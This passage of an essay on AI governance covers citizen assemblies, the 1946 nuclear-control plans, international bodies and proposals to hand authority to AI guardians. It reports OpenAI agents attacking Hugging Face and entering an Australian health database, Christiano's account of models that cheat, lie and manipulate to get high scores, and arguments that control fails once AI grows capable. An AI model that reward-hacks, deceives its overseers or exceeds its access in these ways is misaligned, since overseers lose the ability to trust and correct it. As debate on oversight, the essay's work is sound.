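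The report came out on 13 October, about five months after the launch and a few weeks later than the programme's director had told Government Technology to expect. This was still much faster than a statute. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support as holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state had asked mainly about jobs, but participants went well beyond that. One wanted to make AI companies "open up their black box".

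It is uncertain how much effect this will have. In May, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to incorporate the findings into their work on AI and employment "to the extent practicable" (quoted in Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*), and the agencies will mostly decide what is practicable.

A law that took its final form on 19 September makes the programme permanent from January 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), the leader of either house of the legislature or the governor's secretary of government operations can choose a topic. Outside organisations that help pay for the programme may not choose topics or take part in the deliberation, which closes one route for industry influence. The programme's office must tell the legislature every year whether the state adopted earlier recommendations and whether they solved the problem.

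That yearly report is a good answer to the complaint that governments ignore such advice, because officials must record what they did with it. They do not have to give reasons for rejecting it. The office must recruit a diverse group but does not have to use a lottery. It has to run a deliberation only if the legislature provides the money, another state body pays, or the governor has declared an emergency. A legislature that disliked the recommendations could stop the programme by leaving it out of the budget.

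### Giving citizens a say over the frontier

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council with more leverage. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would take a three-month course on AI and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions, the documents that set out a model's values. Only companies that trained their models on one of the three could win certain federal contracts. Companies could refuse, but few would want to lose those contracts, and Frazier expects private customers to prefer the same models. The Commerce Department's testing centre could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, so the public's choices need not be two years out of date.

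Contracts would give the council the kind of power over developers that the root zone gives ICANN. But its members would choose from constitutions submitted by AI companies and research groups or through petitions with at least 100,000 signatures, and industry experts would help write the course. The members would also decide only how a model should behave, not whether a company should build it.

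Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want citizens to make that larger decision. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Tang was the first head of Taiwan's digital ministry. They compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to Rousseau's stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch a stag and eat for days. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare for himself, but then the others go hungry. Everyone would rather share the stag, so hunters leave only if they expect others to leave first.

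Suppose two companies can each race or pace their AI development. Pacing is worth 4 to each if both do it and nothing to a company that does it alone, while racing is worth 3 whatever the other does. If a company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, so it should pace only when *p* is above three-quarters. Making the rival's restraint more believable can therefore change the company's decision, without a world government to force it. Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness whom all sides trust. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and states, because a rival government would not trust evaluators hired by the companies.

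The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing ahead of a rival that holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*, and reassurance would not help. Landemore and Tang believe that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. An executive who thinks disaster is unlikely will disagree.

The US government might also find it easy to dismiss an assembly chosen by a fair lottery. In a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide, about 175 would live in China, about as many in India and only about 40 in the United States. Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. The Global Assembly of 2021, which chose 100 people by lottery to deliberate on climate change, presented its declaration at the UN summit in Glasgow, but the negotiators had no duty to respond. Campaigners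 at the Citizens' Track on AI now want to give citizens' deliberation a formal place in international talks on AI, which would at least bring its conclusions to the governments that have to carry them out.

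## International bodies as trustees

A government that slows its AI companies on the advice of a citizens' assembly has the same problem as a company that pauses alone, because foreign rivals can use the time to overtake it. An American order can halt every developer in the United States but none in China. The main argument for an international body is that a country loses its position by slowing down only if the others carry on, so an authority over all of them could slow the whole field without changing who leads it. Some company leaders agree that they need something of the kind. At the G7 summit in June 2026, SecurityWeek reports, Altman asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails, and said that AI safety should not be left to technology companies.

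An international body governing AI would be a trustee, a steward in the strict sense, for people in every country. Governments seriously discussed creating a similar body for nuclear energy in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee to study the international control of atomic energy. Its chairmen were his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its report, which the committee finished in March. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the report the most detailed American proposal of its kind.

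The consultants thought inspection would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch for small diversions and guess at each government's intentions. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would do the dangerous work itself. It would:

- own and run the mining and refining of all the raw materials for atomic energy;
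- operate every plant that could produce material for weapons, and do its own research on peaceful and military uses;
- supply fuel to national power stations, which it would license and inspect.

Any government that ran a dangerous plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority's scientists would also work at the forefront of their field, so they would recognise a secret project sooner than inspectors who only checked records. If the scheme collapsed, governments might seize the authority's plants on their own soil, so the authority would spread them among countries to stop any one from gaining a large advantage. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages and could keep making bombs until the authority existed.

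The plan relied on "denatured" fuel that the consultants believed nobody could turn into a bomb, but such fuel is not possible. Some of the world's best physicists had therefore drawn the line between safe and dangerous work in the wrong place. An AI authority with a fixed list of dangerous activities could easily make the same mistake.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version of the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he changed it because he wanted to look like its author, protect the United States if the plan failed, and keep private industry in the business. His version left mining and refining to private companies, licensed or inspected by the authority. It threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and barred the Security Council's permanent members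 from vetoing that punishment.

Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up much. The United States could then have withdrawn with little loss. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to give them up in return for promises that the UN could not enforce over a Soviet veto. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it.

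Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure had several causes, any one of which would have been enough. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 American officials had lost any hope they had for the plan, and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. Neither paused its weapons programme during the talks. The American monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949. The test surprised most US intelligence analysts, although two senior American science advisers had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years.

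As Zaidi and Dafoe stress, one failure can't show that such schemes always fail. It is more surprising that the United States adopted the idea as official policy less than a year after Hiroshima, while it had a monopoly on the bomb. Idealists supported it, but so did Byrnes, who had taken a hard line with the Soviet Union until he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

AI would in several ways be harder to put under one authority than nuclear technology would have been in 1946. Private companies build AI and already sell it all over the world, whereas nuclear power had no customers then. Outsiders can detect a bomb test more easily than a training run. A nuclear-armed state also gains little from more warheads once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody has identified a comparable point at which better AI stops being worth having. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's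 great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than Washington and Moscow did. They also pointed out in 2021 that Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, while AI might do no visible harm before governments had to act. The attack on Hugging Face has since become a visible, though mild, example of such harm.

### Inspection, shared ownership and overlapping bodies

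Governments have since built less ambitious bodies, which differ in what they can see and what they can stop.

| Model | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (never built) | All legal dangerous work, since it would do that work itself | Its own plants; elsewhere, only what the great powers would fight to stop |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear material that states declare, and more where they have agreed to wider access | Nothing directly; it reports breaches to the Security Council |
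| Intelsat | Everything in its own satellite network | Its own projects |
| Overlapping bodies | Whatever governments and companies agree to show each one | Little directly, though trade, banks and reputation can add pressure |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the kind of inspections that Oppenheimer's group thought insufficient. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let its inspectors check that no nuclear material has gone missing. The group was partly right. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. Governments agreed on stronger inspection powers in 1997, but each state can choose whether to accept them. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.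 Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s, and inspections are probably part of the reason.

The IAEA mostly inspects weaker countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their weapons programmes. An AI inspectorate would be most needed in the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse it.

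The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964 as a jointly owned organization to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Comsat, a private company Congress had created for the purpose, held about 61% and managed the system, so the other members could not outvote it. They joined anyway because few of them could have built satellites alone. Under new agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a model for building AGI, since a few countries could start without waiting for the rest, and the leading country could accept a majority stake that it would later dilute.

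Members of a joint AI laboratory would see all its work but not that of other laboratories. Countries outside it could build their own, as the Soviet Union did when it stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik. Two satellite networks did little harm, but if China responded to a Western AI project in the same way, two large government-funded projects would be racing each other.

Overlapping bodies can sometimes enforce rules without a treaty. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review each other's laws, and it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat payments to those countries with suspicion, which gives the listed governments a reason to change their laws. A similar list for AI might make chip sellers and cloud companies wary of countries that allow untested frontier models. It would put much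 less pressure on the countries that make the chips and are home to the cloud companies.

### One institution or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. They found that a central institution has more influence. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures altogether for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization's rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to adopt HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its members took almost thirty years to agree to phase them down. And when several bodies meet at once, poor countries and charities can't afford to attend every meeting.

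Central institutions take a long time to build, however. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, after eight months of talks, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut, about an eighth as much per month of talks. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and know much more about the technology.

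A single institution also gives lobbyists one target, though powerful states and companies have an advantage in a system of many bodies too, because they can send people to every meeting. A central body that fails could discredit later attempts, and one that survives without achieving anything could block them. Separate bodies are unlikely to all fail at once.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, because stricter rules keep more countries out. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has since left it twice. The trade-off looks different for AI, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. A strict agreement between those two alone would cover most of the danger, while a lax one signed by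 190 other countries would cover very little.

They concluded that an adaptable central body with a manageable remit would help, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than having no central body. They advised watching whether the existing bodies began to coordinate on their own.

### Where things stood in late 2026

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

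The UN's bodies inform and discuss. In 2024 an advisory group recommended that the UN create a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and several smaller offices, according to a message from Secretary-General Guterres reproduced in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. None was an inspectorate. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess what scientists know and don't know about AI, but they are not allowed to tell governments what to do. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reports that the panel's first preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, warned of cyberattacks and of superintelligence that could become difficult to control. The panel has also described how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In Bovens's terms,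 the panel can ask questions, but companies have no duty to answer them.

In September, more than 20 leaders endorsed a call by the prime ministers of Norway and Finland for mandatory independent testing before deployment and international reporting of incidents, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help states verify each other's conduct and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Singapore's foreign minister suggested a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Governments did this for climate change, and adopted the Kyoto Protocol five years after the convention.

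The United States rejects global governance of AI. Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that talks on AI must not drift towards global governance. At home, Trump explained why he did not want deeper cooperation with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." By contrast, American officials in 1946 offered to give up their monopoly on nuclear weapons, on conditions that suited them, having begun by assuming that their lead would be short. Washington now prefers partnerships among free-market economies, which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as an alternative to a global framework.

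China says it favours oversight within the UN. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based framework soon and attacked "digital hegemony" in the same debate. But China did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call. A consensus-based framework would also let any large country block a rule it disliked. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that China suspects agreed limits on the pace of development could hold back its own developers. A country that is behind has good reason to support a forum for sharing technology and to be wary of one that would keep every country in its current position.

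### The Paris Call and the incident channel

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the governments as France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain, while Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the British government attended the meeting.

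ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to develop a common method for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers will admit qualified independent evaluators and build ways to shut their systems down. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when large-scale damage crosses borders.

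The repository could be useful even without Google, because outsiders could compare models tested in the same way. But the declaration is not binding, and the company that runs a system keeps the power to shut it down. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

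Two weeks later, at a conference in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the United States and China made a much narrower agreement to hold regular talks and set up a channel to warn each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI" for super intelligence where Beijing wrote AI. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the attack for an act of war, and a prompt call through the channel could persuade it otherwise.

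To pass on a warning about an AI incident, Washington would have to know about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for warning each other. California's law gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the reports go to a state office.

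In 1971, Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Their task was easier than setting up a US-China channel for AI alerts, because both knew what counted as a nuclear explosion. In mid-November, two months after the summit between Trump and Xi, public statements still did not say who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment.

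### Whom a trustee would answer to

The 1946 quarrel over the veto was partly about who would control the authority. It would have answered to five great powers, each able to protect itself, if they had the veto, and otherwise to a majority that then usually sided with the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a state that broke the agreement was the threat of war, and no state needed the UN's permission to make that threat.

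Kratsios gave the Security Council a simpler answer, quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*: "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf." He said other countries should do the same for their own people. Voters can at least dismiss their own legislators. But Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and Australians have no vote in congressional elections, even though an American company's agent entered an Australian health database.

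Dahl shared some of this distrust of international bodies. "Can International Organizations Be Democratic?" (1999) argues that they cannot, because citizens already have little influence over their own country's foreign policy and would have even less over officials whom many governments appoint together. Dahl thought countries should count this loss of democratic control as a disadvantage of such organisations, but he did not conclude that countries should do without them. An international body for AI should be compared with the present arrangement, in which most of the world already lacks democratic control over AI.

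Voting rules would determine who held power. If each state had one vote, as in the General Assembly, the least populous two-thirds of UN members could pass a decision while representing about 8% of the world's people. If votes were weighted by investment, as in Intelsat, the countries with the largest AI companies would supervise themselves.

The International Seabed Authority combines the two principles. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the deep ocean floor as belonging to humanity and makes the authority act on humanity's behalf, which is as close as international law comes to a trustee for everyone. After rich countries objected to the original terms, a 1994 agreement let groups on its 36-member council, such as the largest investors in seabed mining, block decisions. The United States still never joined. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits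 for American companies to mine the international seabed under American law. Washington might also stay out of a trustee for AI, even if it were offered a similar right to block decisions.

The people a trustee is supposed to serve also need some way to complain about it. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. Victims sued in New York, but the courts dismissed the case because the UN has legal immunity. The World Bank set up an Inspection Panel in 1993 to investigate complaints from people its projects may have harmed. The panel reports to the bank's directors rather than its managers, but it cannot order compensation. An authority that ran its own AI laboratory, as Oppenheimer's group wanted for atomic energy, would need a complaints body with the power to do so.

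## AI systems as guardians

Companies, presidents, inspectors, citizens' assemblies and international officials share some weaknesses as stewards of AI. They have careers, rivals and voters to think about, and they can't review work nearly as fast as AI systems produce it. Some people who study AI would therefore give authority over its further development to a sufficiently capable and well-intentioned AI system. Its role would resemble that of Plato's guardians, the philosophers he thought should rule.

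### Goertzel's AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out the best-known version of the idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and developed it in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict or control what follows. Goertzel feared that a few hundred disaffected but well-trained people could soon do enormous damage with AI or synthetic biology, and that regulators were too slow to prevent it. He also thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly. He suggested first building a more limited system to keep order while people worked on that problem.

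The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which Goertzel considered only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. Its programmed goals would include:

- strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job;
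- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- avoiding any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance;
- considering thoughtful people's suggestions that it had misread its goals;
- ceding control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But his nanny would hand the world to another AI rather than to the people it had looked after. Its term would be 200 years, 400 times as long as a Roman dictator's, so nobody who agreed to it would live to see it end. Goertzel called that length arbitrary and said people might launch the nanny again if they had not solved the hard problems by then.

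His argument has five premises. Halting technological progress is impractical. Technology lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage. People will find technology increasingly hard to monitor. An AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

According to the wiki entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the claim that a nanny would be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, because they thought a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel could fairly answer that a system that never rewrites itself avoids one of the worst of these problems, which is keeping its goals intact while its mind changes. But the nanny would still have to judge correctly what a strong majority of the world's people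 would oppose, with no independent count to check its judgment.

The proposal also fits badly with the premise that nobody can halt technology. Goertzel accepted that installing an AI nanny would require either unusually close cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party imposing it on everyone else. Governments that trusted each other enough to share control of the world's cameras and robots could probably agree to limit a small number of AI companies.

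Goertzel also imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took charge, when nobody could undo the mistake. He replied only "Oops." He admitted that the scheme was odious and asked for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

### The 2026 dispute over handoverism

By November 2026 several developers expected to build superintelligence soon, and critics were using "handoverism" to mean planning to let AI systems take over important decisions from people. On 25 November the news site Axios reported that the view was common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources claimed that some employees associated with Amodei believed people will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic disputed this account.

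Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which appears in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a bad idea" and compared the idea to the ancient argument that autocrats decide faster and better than democracies. Even if they did, he thought, efficiency would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Estlund's reply to the argument for guardians is similar, that being right does not give anyone the authority to rule.

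Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, found the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception he found was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points to two remarks the post did not address. In late 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to people, and in February 2026 he said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The 2024 remark was a forecast and does not show that he welcomed the prospect. The 2026 remark may fit his post's distinction between governing the world and automating a particular task, such as driving a car.

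That distinction is hardest to maintain in AI research, where the task is to build the next model. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei repeated in his post that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but did not say how much supervision would be enough.

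Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, also disavowed handoverism. Leike gives a reason for caution in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, where he says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models "aren't really superhuman yet". Success with today's models is therefore weak evidence that anyone could trust a system capable enough to be Goertzel's nanny.

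Executives at rival companies also rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that if a cure for cancer meant losing "all agency and control", it would be "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called handover a "silent consensus" and told Axios that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it thought it was good. Ball also opposes a handover, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*.

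The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Goertzel, by contrast, wanted a system that would strongly resist changing its goals. A guardian with fixed goals would preserve any mistakes its designers made in choosing them, while a reflective one might adopt values that the people who appointed it would have rejected.

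*AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, slows AI development but still ends in a handover to AI. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models. They and most other countries would then hold AI at the level of top human experts until about 2040 while researchers learned to verify its honesty. Only after that would AI gradually receive control of infrastructure and the armed forces.

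### Whether there is another plan

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Its main argument applies even to a well-intentioned guardian, because a perfectly aligned AI that was vastly beyond people's understanding might still be beyond their control. OpenAI therefore wants limits, such as those on perplexity, even if alignment succeeds, though they could loosen as people's own abilities grow. It left society to decide how far AI should eventually surpass people, but proposed no procedure for deciding.

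Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unpopular but have nothing better to offer. Every alternative he has heard seems either worse or too unstable to last. For example, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, with the aligned systems staying ahead of the misaligned ones. Mowshowitz observes that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. *AI #197* argues that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" and concludes that companies without a good plan should not build superintelligence.

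Opposing a handover may not be enough to prevent one, because companies compete. If an AI makes better decisions than a manager, a company that keeps overruling it will lose to one that does not. The safety nonprofit Redwood Research argues in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that refusing to defer becomes a greater disadvantage as AI improves, and that control stops being feasible once systems are capable enough. Deferring here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. Redwood thinks this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

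Companies face this pressure because they choose separately, so a rule binding all of them would remove much of it. Common Dreams reports a related criticism from the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who said Wang had warned against a handover without suggesting that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that the US negotiate with China to make the halt international. The plan's success depends on two governments that have so far agreed on little more than an incident channel, but the lack of an easier plan does not make a handover safe.

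### The case for an AI guardian

An AI guardian's clearest advantage would be speed. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people. No committee could supervise each of them. An AI guardian could read every log as the agents produced it and stop an attack before a person had opened the first alert.

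An AI guardian would own no shares, need no campaign donations and have no prospect of a job with the companies it supervised. Unlike a human official, it could face thousands of simulated crises before it took office.

An AI might pass Dahl's test for would-be guardians by proposing policies in a dozen fields that satisfied the specialists in each, which no philosopher has come close to doing. Goertzel also dismissed the worry that power would corrupt an AI. He considered such corruption a fact about human psychology, and argued that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy.

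*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raises the possibility that AI systems in charge would slow development down, though people usually assume they would speed everything up. An AI that understood the danger of a badly designed successor might be more patient than a company trying to ship before its rivals.

The weakest part of this case is the assumption about motives. An AI guardian might own no shares, but a developer with shareholders would still decide how to train it. Even an honest developer might not produce the motives it intended. Christiano argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores, and that these models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Goertzel's answer does not cover this behavior, which doesn't require greed or corruption in the human sense. A model that had learned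 to please its examiners might also do very well in Dahl's test and in the simulated crises.

### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the guardian would fail as a government even if developers solved this problem and it sincerely tried to do its job. Rost's reason is that theories of good government assume that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind. Citizens can judge a ruler's reasons only if they could in principle understand them.

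The authority Rost examines is much weaker than Goertzel's nanny. It would have a narrow job, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and human institutions would keep every other power. They could override, suspend or dissolve it, and would have to reauthorise it periodically. Rost tests the arrangement on six dimensions, each a necessary condition, and compares it with existing institutions.

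| Dimension | What it asks | Existing case | Result for superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Software used in criminal sentencing | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone question and sanction it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Depends on technical progress; contested |
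| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' checks on EU laws | Fails; better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

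The legitimacy test comes mainly from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a government must be able to justify its use of power with reasons that its citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from people from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. The sentencing software COMPAS is an example of hidden reasoning, because its calculation was simple but its developer kept it a trade secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult its scores, with warnings, but not base a sentence on them alone. Better tools or a disclosure order can expose hidden reasoning, but they cannot help if the guardian is useful precisely because it thinks in ways that people cannot.

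The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. On this view, a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. When an institution has this kind of power, reformers can rewrite its mandate or replace its officials. A superintelligence's power would come from being far more capable than people, and no institutional reform would close that gap. A right to override the guardian would mean little if nobody could exercise it when the guardian resisted.

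Rost thinks a guardian's remit would spread even if everyone involved behaved properly. Legislatures would see it doing well and delegate more to it. In a crisis it would act beyond its mandate, succeed, and get approval afterwards. The boundaries between subjects are also vague, so somebody could always argue that the next problem was part of the last one. The EU's experience shows how weak formal limits can be. Its laws are meant to respect subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a matter should handle it. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on collective action breached this principle. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said the reason was a lack of support among governments.

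A single guardian would not be resilient. If its goals drifted or its designers had made an error, no equal institution could catch the mistake. Rost thinks several AI systems that checked each other might fix this, and that courts able to enforce a precise mandate might help with subsidiarity.

Rost does not count accountability and corrigibility among the structural failures, since better methods of reading a model's reasoning, or of guaranteeing that it accepts correction, might fix both. This seems too optimistic about accountability. A forum that could read a superintelligence's explanation would still have to understand it to judge it, and the same difficulty undermines legitimacy. Rost partly concedes this. A central bank can be obscure about its reasoning and still have to answer to a parliament that can replace its governor, so the other checks still work when one is weak. But when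 the overseers cannot evaluate anything the guardian does, all the checks fail together.

An obvious objection is that Rost's test is unfair to AI guardians, because its standards come from democratic theory and a being that nobody can understand will naturally fail a requirement that people understand it. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same standards. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but a defender of AI guardians can still say they are the wrong standards for a different kind of mind. Rost's better reply is to state the theory's commitments openly and ask, at each failure, whether to give up the proposal or the theory. Somebody who cares only about results will want to give up the theory, but they still have to explain how people would know that the results were good.

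### How people check those who know more

People often check experts whose work they could not do themselves. In an American malpractice trial, for example, jurors decide whether a surgeon was negligent by relying on other surgeons who testify for each side.

The Bank of England has a 2% inflation target, and its governor must write a public letter when inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%. People could see that something had gone wrong without understanding the Bank's models, but deciding whether the Bank or energy prices were to blame took more knowledge. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he reported in 2024 that some of its key software was out of date.

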